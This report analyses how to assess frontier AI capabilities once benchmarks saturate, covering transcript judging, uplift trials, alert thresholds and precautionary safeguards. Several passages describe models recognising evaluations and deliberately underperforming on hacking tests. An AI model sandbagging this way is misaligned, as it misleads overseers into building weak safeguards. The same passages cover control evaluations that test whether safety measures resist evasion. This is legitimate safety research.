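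### Reading how models solved easy tasks

Two models may solve the same task in very different ways. One goes straight to the answer, while the other tries six things first and succeeds by luck. Both get the same score, but the difference is visible in the transcript, the full record of what each model wrote and did.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study published in October by LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions, tested whether such differences can predict ability on harder tasks. The researchers simulated saturation with past models and benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to predict the next. They counted a task as saturated if the three strongest models in the earlier group had all solved it. They used the remaining tasks only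 to measure each newer model's true ability, and withheld that measurement from the prediction methods.

The main results cover 16 newer models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. The most successful method was pairwise judging, in which a language model from the earlier group sees a task with two correct transcripts and picks the one it thinks came from the more capable model. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders, in case the judge favoured whichever transcript came first. They used comparisons among earlier models, whose abilities were known, to learn how the judge's preferences relate to differences in ability, and then used comparisons with newer models to place those models on the same scale.

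Pairwise judging had an average squared error of 0.26, 5.3 times smaller than the baseline's 1.37. Without squaring, the typical miss fell from about 1.2 units to 0.5. Three other methods, which gave each transcript its own mark or used features such as its length, had average squared errors of 0.86 to 1.01 and were not reliably better than the baseline.

The baseline is weak, however. It gives every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, whereas most forecasters would extend the trend. The study's estimates for individual models allow a rough comparison. Average coding ability in its sample was −0.91 in early 2025, 0.31 in late 2025 and 1.33 in early 2026. Assuming the first gain would repeat gives a forecast of 1.52 for early 2026. For those eight models, this forecast cuts the squared error about eightfold compared with the baseline, from 1.15 to 0.14. Pairwise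 judging cut it fifteenfold by the study's figures, which aren't strictly comparable because they measure ability only on the harder tasks. In cybersecurity, the corresponding cuts are six- or sevenfold for the trend and eight- or ninefold for the judges.

A simple trend would therefore have captured much of the gain in both fields. But it gives the same estimate to every model released in the same half-year, so it can't identify an unusually strong one, which is the model a safety team most needs to find.

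Judges from late 2024 failed in a case of this kind when the first reasoning models in the sample appeared in early 2025. They placed the models' mathematical ability 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, which is more than the average model in the sample improved in that half-year (about 1.4 units). The squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three others. Hiding the reasoning from the judges roughly halved the error, so the longer transcripts were only part of the cause.

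Other checks in the study show how far the method could help with a full safety suite:

- **Kind of task.** Pairwise judging clearly beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity, where models use tools over many steps. In science and mathematics the advantage was not statistically significant.
- **How full the suite is.** When the researchers kept only tasks that every model in the period had solved, the error rose from 0.19 of the baseline's to 0.49. In coding it rose only from 0.07 to 0.19, but in science the judges did worse than the baseline.
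- **Hidden reasoning.** Without the models' reasoning, the error grew three to four times in coding, cybersecurity and science. Companies usually hide this reasoning from outsiders, though the judges still beat the baseline on all six closed models tried in coding.
- **Price.** Judging cost $55 to $105 for a half-year's group of models, a tiny fraction of the cost of timing people on long tasks.

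The method also needs earlier models of known ability, which the study measured with the harder tasks. A developer whose suite has saturated may have such measurements for the last few models it tested before then. It can use them to judge the next generation, but it has to judge the generation after that against estimates, or against models two generations behind. In science, the only field where the study tried older reference models, the squared error for early-2026 models was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year, 0.47 with references from a year before and 10.39 with references from 2023. Transcripts can probably extend measurement one generation past the ceiling, after which someone has to write harder tasks again.

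### Trials with people

Uplift trials compare people who use a model with people who don't, so they come closer to measuring the danger that biological thresholds describe. Anterola and colleagues rate Anthropic's trials with experts as the most relevant of the biological tests they reviewed, but note that other companies can't replicate them and that the procedure isn't standardised.

A trial on paper is fairly cheap. In Anthropic's trial, 20 molecular biologists had up to 20 hours each to design new workflows. That is at most 400 hours of expert time, which would cost around $125,000 at the rate of about $310 an hour implied by the METR staff member's estimate. Laboratory trials take months, so the models they test are old by the time results come out. Participants in the wet-lab trial that found no significant effect used models from mid-2025, which are now more than a year old.

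Small trials can detect only large effects. In that wet-lab trial, about 7% of the people with only the internet succeeded. With 153 participants split evenly, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the model raises that rate to about 23%, more than triple. Detecting a doubling to 14% would take about 600 people. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from those models on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

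Anthropic's virology protocol trial has a related problem. Besides critical failures, it measures how many times better people score with the model than without it. According to Anterola and colleagues, this ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just under the mark of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance, and Opus 4.6 was then slightly less helpful. They note that these figures come from small samples without confidence intervals, so both the approach to 2 and the later drop may be due to chance. They add that a model may perform below its ability if it recognises that it is in a trial.

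An example with invented group sizes shows how imprecise such a ratio is. Suppose each group has ten people, the group with the model averages 0.61, the other averages 0.31, and individual scores typically differ from the average by 0.15. The ratio is 1.97, but its 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.8. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 either side of the ratio would take more than 400 people in each group, and there may not be that many suitable virologists willing to take part. The ratio also has a ceiling. If scores can't exceed 1 and the group without the model averages 0.31, the ratio can't exceed 3.2, and giving that group more time would lower the limit by raising its average.

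Affordable trials can detect large effects, such as the gains of the novices who wrote virus protocols and of the molecular biologists who designed workflows. But both gains were in written work, where improvements may not matter much to the final outcome. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so raising one stage's success rate from 90% to 100% raises the attack's chance of success by only a ninth, while raising another's from 5% to 15% triples it.

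For this reason, Anterola and colleagues would require evidence that a model helps attackers at the stages that currently block them: acquiring the material, turning it into a usable form and delivering it. Further gains on tests of ideas and laboratory troubleshooting would not count, because models already do well on them. Anterola and colleagues propose asking specialists for the probability of success at each stage, with and without a model, and combining the answers in a simulation that carries their uncertainty through to the result. Nobody has published such estimates for biology in a form that several companies accept, so the proposed threshold can't yet be applied to any model.

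## Would a lower pass mark or a precautionary rule solve the problem?

Developers already use two approaches that might remove the need to measure ability near the top of a suite. They treat a lower score as an early warning and act on it, or they apply the safeguards for a threshold as soon as their tests can no longer show that a model falls short of the threshold.

### A warning at 50%

In the earlier example, the suite has 100 equally difficult questions and the best models gain one logit every six months. A model that scores 50% has an ability of 0 logits, and one that scores 90% has 2.2. A developer that issues a warning at 50% therefore has about 13 months (2.2 × 6) before models reach 90%. The suite is also most precise at 50%, where luck typically shifts the crossing date by a little over a month, compared with two months at 90%.

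| Warning mark | Months until models reach 90% | The same, if progress doubles in speed after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18.3 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| 70% | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 4.9 | 2.4 |

The last column is plausible, since Ho and colleagues found that progress across the industry roughly doubled in speed around April 2024. The lead time also shrinks because a developer learns that models have passed 50% only when it tests one. If it tests every six months, it may find out up to six months late, which leaves 7 to 13 months of lead time.

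A score of 50% is also further from dangerous ability. Suppose the developer's best guess is that danger begins at the ability that earns 90%, and the error in that guess has a standard deviation of 1.5 logits. An alarm at 90% then comes too late half the time, while an alarm at 50% comes too late only about 7% of the time. But in about one case in nine, the 50% alarm goes off more than two years before the danger begins. The middle 80% of possible lead times runs from under two months to about 25 months, so a developer that starts expensive work at the warning has little idea how long it has to finish.

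### Google's alerts

Google builds this kind of margin into its tests and calls it a safety buffer. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google sets each alert threshold to catch a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. According to the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, if a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level.

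In the 100-question example, with the alert at 50% and a test every six months, that assumption holds unless progress runs at more than 2.2 times the expected pace. But detecting the crossing in time does not ensure that safeguards are ready. Google's framework allows the company to wait until a model reaches a level before deciding on specific safeguards. If the safeguards take a year to build, a buffer of one test interval is too short.

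Models have been setting off Google's alert for Cyber Uplift Level 1, the company's first critical level for cyberattacks, since at least November 2025. By then, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a model had crossed the alert without reaching the level itself. The alert was based on eight challenges covering reconnaissance, building tools, using them and avoiding detection. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also set it off, and by October 2026 Google couldn't rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the level.

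Whether this was a useful warning or a long false alarm depends on what Google did with the time. It got at least ten months, about what one would expect from the invented example.

Once every new model sets off an alert, Google's framework lets the company raise the alert threshold, provided that models are still far from the critical level. The company may also adjust alerts or test more often if faster progress makes the buffer too small. A higher threshold can again separate one model from the next, but moving it from 50% to 70% in the 100-question example shortens the warning by five months. Raising it is also safe only if Google has good evidence from outside the alert tests that the critical level is far off, and outsiders can't easily check this. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the update's new tracked levels but found that the framework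 still relied on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

An early warning also fails if a model does badly on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart describe a system that recognises a test of its hacking skills and underperforms, which leads the developer to build security that is too weak. How often this happens is unknown. thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Argon recognises evaluations much more often than earlier Gemini models did, though the evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. A lower pass mark doesn't help, because a model that can hold its score below 90% can also hold it below 50%.

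### The case for keeping expert parity

Many people would object that the expert baseline was chosen for a reason. If a threshold concerns replacing scarce specialists, the natural test is whether the model does the work as well as they do. That test makes sense whether the specialists score 22% or 90%. On a suite where experts score 90%, a score of 50%, or any other score below 90%, shows that a model is worse than an expert.

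The objection is right that lowering the pass mark would change what passing means, but the mark doesn't have to be near the ceiling to keep its meaning. A designer can keep expert parity as the test and choose questions that experts answer correctly about half the time, which puts the mark where the suite measures best. The Virology Capabilities Test comes fairly close to this, and its expert mark has caused little trouble. The drawback is that harder questions have less reliable answer keys.

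Matching expert performance also matters less for some threats. Anthropic's lower biological threshold concerns people with basic technical training, who might gain a lot from a model that is clearly worse than a virologist. A pass mark below expert level could be more meaningful for this threshold if we knew how much help a model at that level gives, but no one does.

A warning mark works only if models score below it when testing starts. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting lab protocols. Human experts with internet access scored about 79%. A developer that adopted the benchmark on its release day and set a warning at 50% would have had two months at most before a model came within about four points of the experts.

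On an open-ended scale, the alert can even be set above expert level. Google scales scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, so that 1 matches the human reference. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27. On one task, the newer model cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google still placed the model below its alert for AI research. That is defensible, since beating people at tasks of about eight hours is far from running a research programme. But the model card doesn't give the alert score, so nobody outside Google can work out how much warning is left.

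### Safeguards whenever in doubt

A precautionary rule also removes the need for a precise score, because a developer applies the safeguards for a threshold unless it can show that the model is below that threshold. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 and the lower biological threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI did it for its cyberattack threshold in February 2026.

Simple arithmetic supports the rule. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the capability, *H* the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* their cost. The safeguards are worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *C*. If the harm is 20 times the cost, the developer should apply them whenever *p* is above 5%. In the invented example of a rule-out test, the evaluator's estimate of *p* after a high score was about 38%. A better test might have moved it to 25% or 65%, but the decision would have been the same.

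Experience also gives the precautionary rule some support. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it reported that its safeguards for the lower biological threshold had proved feasible at reasonable cost, and that the rule had pushed the company to build increasingly accurate filters for dangerous content. Some other companies then adopted similar filters. None of this required settling whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

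The rule also depends heavily on the quality of the tests. In the same example, the evaluator's initial probability was above 5%, so safeguards apply by default and only a convincing low score removes them. A well-run test could produce such a score, but after poor testing a low score still left the probability at 11%, so the safeguards would stay on. If tests give only a lower bound on ability, as Barnett and Thiergart hold, then on a strict reading the rule would apply to every model. A workable version therefore has to state how low the probability must be for the capability to count as ruled out.

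Testing can also come too late when the danger comes from the model itself. A developer can test for misuse after training and add safeguards before release. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned model could do harm during training or inside the company, before anyone has run the final tests.

### The next threshold

Applying the safeguards for one threshold as a precaution doesn't settle whether a model has reached the next one. When Anthropic moved to its ASL-3 safeguards, its policy also required a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need stronger ones. The company therefore still had to rule out CBRN-4. Six months later, Opus 4.5 came within about one critical failure of the CBRN-4 mark in the virology protocol trial, and the same difficulty arose at the higher threshold.

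The problem is worse when a model gets every question in the suite right. Suppose the next two thresholds are at 5 and 8 logits. We can hardly distinguish these abilities from a perfect score on the 100 questions, so a strict precautionary rule would require the developer to apply both sets of safeguards on the same day, even though the thresholds are 18 months apart at the example's pace. The rule triggers when the suite can no longer rule out a capability, which may be long before a model has it.

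If the safeguards existed, requiring them early would only add expense, but some of the strongest are not yet possible. Anthropic left its higher levels largely undefined, and it now says that the protections its earlier policy outlined for them might be impossible without collective action. It cites a RAND report that considers the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Google recommends a slightly lower RAND security level for a model that could replace any of its AI research teams, and adds that the whole field would have to adopt it.

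A strict rule requires a developer to stop if it can't build the required safeguards. Google DeepMind accepted something like this in the first version of its framework, in 2024. If a model reached its warning marks before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise early-warning tests. More precise tests are a sensible response when they are available, but a developer whose models already score near the top of its test suite is in trouble because it doesn't have them. The 2026 version is less strict, and Google may now judge its security adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models, even when it falls below the recommended level.

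Anthropic instead split its policy into two parts. One lists what the company plans to do whatever others do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it could have kept its old structure by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

Acting on doubt also makes it harder to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and competitors. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity", especially in biology. Its models pass most quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those passes aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. A company can restrict itself because it is unsure, but it is much harder to ask a rival or a legislature to act for that reason, and the safeguards for the next thresholds depend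 on their cooperation.

Some researchers would rather test the safeguards than the model's limits. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer in early 2025 that the argument would have to move from "the AI can't do dangerous things" towards showing that it can't do them under close watch. In control evaluations, which Buck Shlegeris's organisation Redwood Research was developing, human testers play a model trying to get round the safety measures. If the testers are as resourceful as the model would be, there is no need to know exactly how capable the model is. Chan said at the time that the field was "not at all" ready to rely on such tests. Companies have since put more weight on them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has whole sections on how well the safeguards cover dangerous requests and resist attempts to break them.

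Shlegeris predicted in the same article that arguments from inability would fail within a year. He was about right for test suites, since by February 2026 Anthropic had stopped relying on its automated AI research tasks as evidence that a model lacked a capability. But the companies kept making the argument, using staff surveys and expert trials instead of test scores.

### How far continuity carries

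One reason those judgements haven't gone badly wrong may be that each model resembles the last. A safety researcher outside Anthropic, commenting on the Opus 4.5 system card, agreed that the model was very probably below the thresholds for AI research, state-level biological weapons and cyberattacks. He would have been much less sure from the card alone, but he also relied on METR's time horizons and on the assumption that Opus 4.5 followed on from earlier models without a big increase in scale.

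This is a good argument, but it weakens with each release. Suppose a suite last measured a model at 2 logits, the next threshold is at 5, and each release adds one logit on average, with a standard deviation of half a logit. Even if the next model's test scores are uninformative, the chance that it has reached the threshold is far below 1%. The chance is about 8% for the model after that and 50% for the third. Continuity can therefore stand in for a working suite for one release, perhaps two, before a new measurement is needed.

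It also fails for the models that matter most, those that are a much larger jump than usual, as Claude Mythos Preview was. Outsiders often can't predict these jumps because companies seldom publish how much computing power went into a model. The researcher, for example, had to assume that Opus 4.5 wasn't a big scale-up.

Google uses continuity to decide when to repeat its full assessment. It looks at a new version's origin, size and results on general benchmarks, and reassesses fully only if the version is so much more capable that the earlier case for accepting its risks may no longer hold. For AI research, Google also uses evidence about its own progress. Its framework gives the reason that other groups are unlikely to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does, whereas an attacker might put far more effort into misusing a model than Google's testers did. The Argon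 report's first finding on AI research is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Evidence like this has no ceiling, but it shows a speed-up only after one has begun.

### Benchmarks in mid-2027

In a personal opinion written quickly in early 2026, the METR staff member who estimated the cost of the 32-hour tasks predicted that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out danger. If that is right, a precautionary rule based on such benchmarks would then apply to every leading model.

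Recent figures fit that for general tasks. If the best models in September 2026 could finish work that takes a person about 40 hours, and this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 226 hours by June 2027. A suite built in 2026 would need many tasks of nearly six working weeks for its 50% mark to match the June 2027 models.

The claim probably doesn't hold for every benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored so far below the pass marks on OpenAI's protein-binding and DNA design tests that a low score on them could still be informative in mid-2027. But each test covers a narrow skill, and a low score on protein design can't show that a model would be no help with the rest of a weapons programme. Scores on tasks with many steps can also rise suddenly once a model becomes reliable at each step.

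The METR staff member also raises a problem that better testing wouldn't solve. Arguments from inability work only if the models aren't yet dangerous. If models keep improving, they will eventually become dangerous, and an accurate test will then fail to rule the capability out because the model has it.
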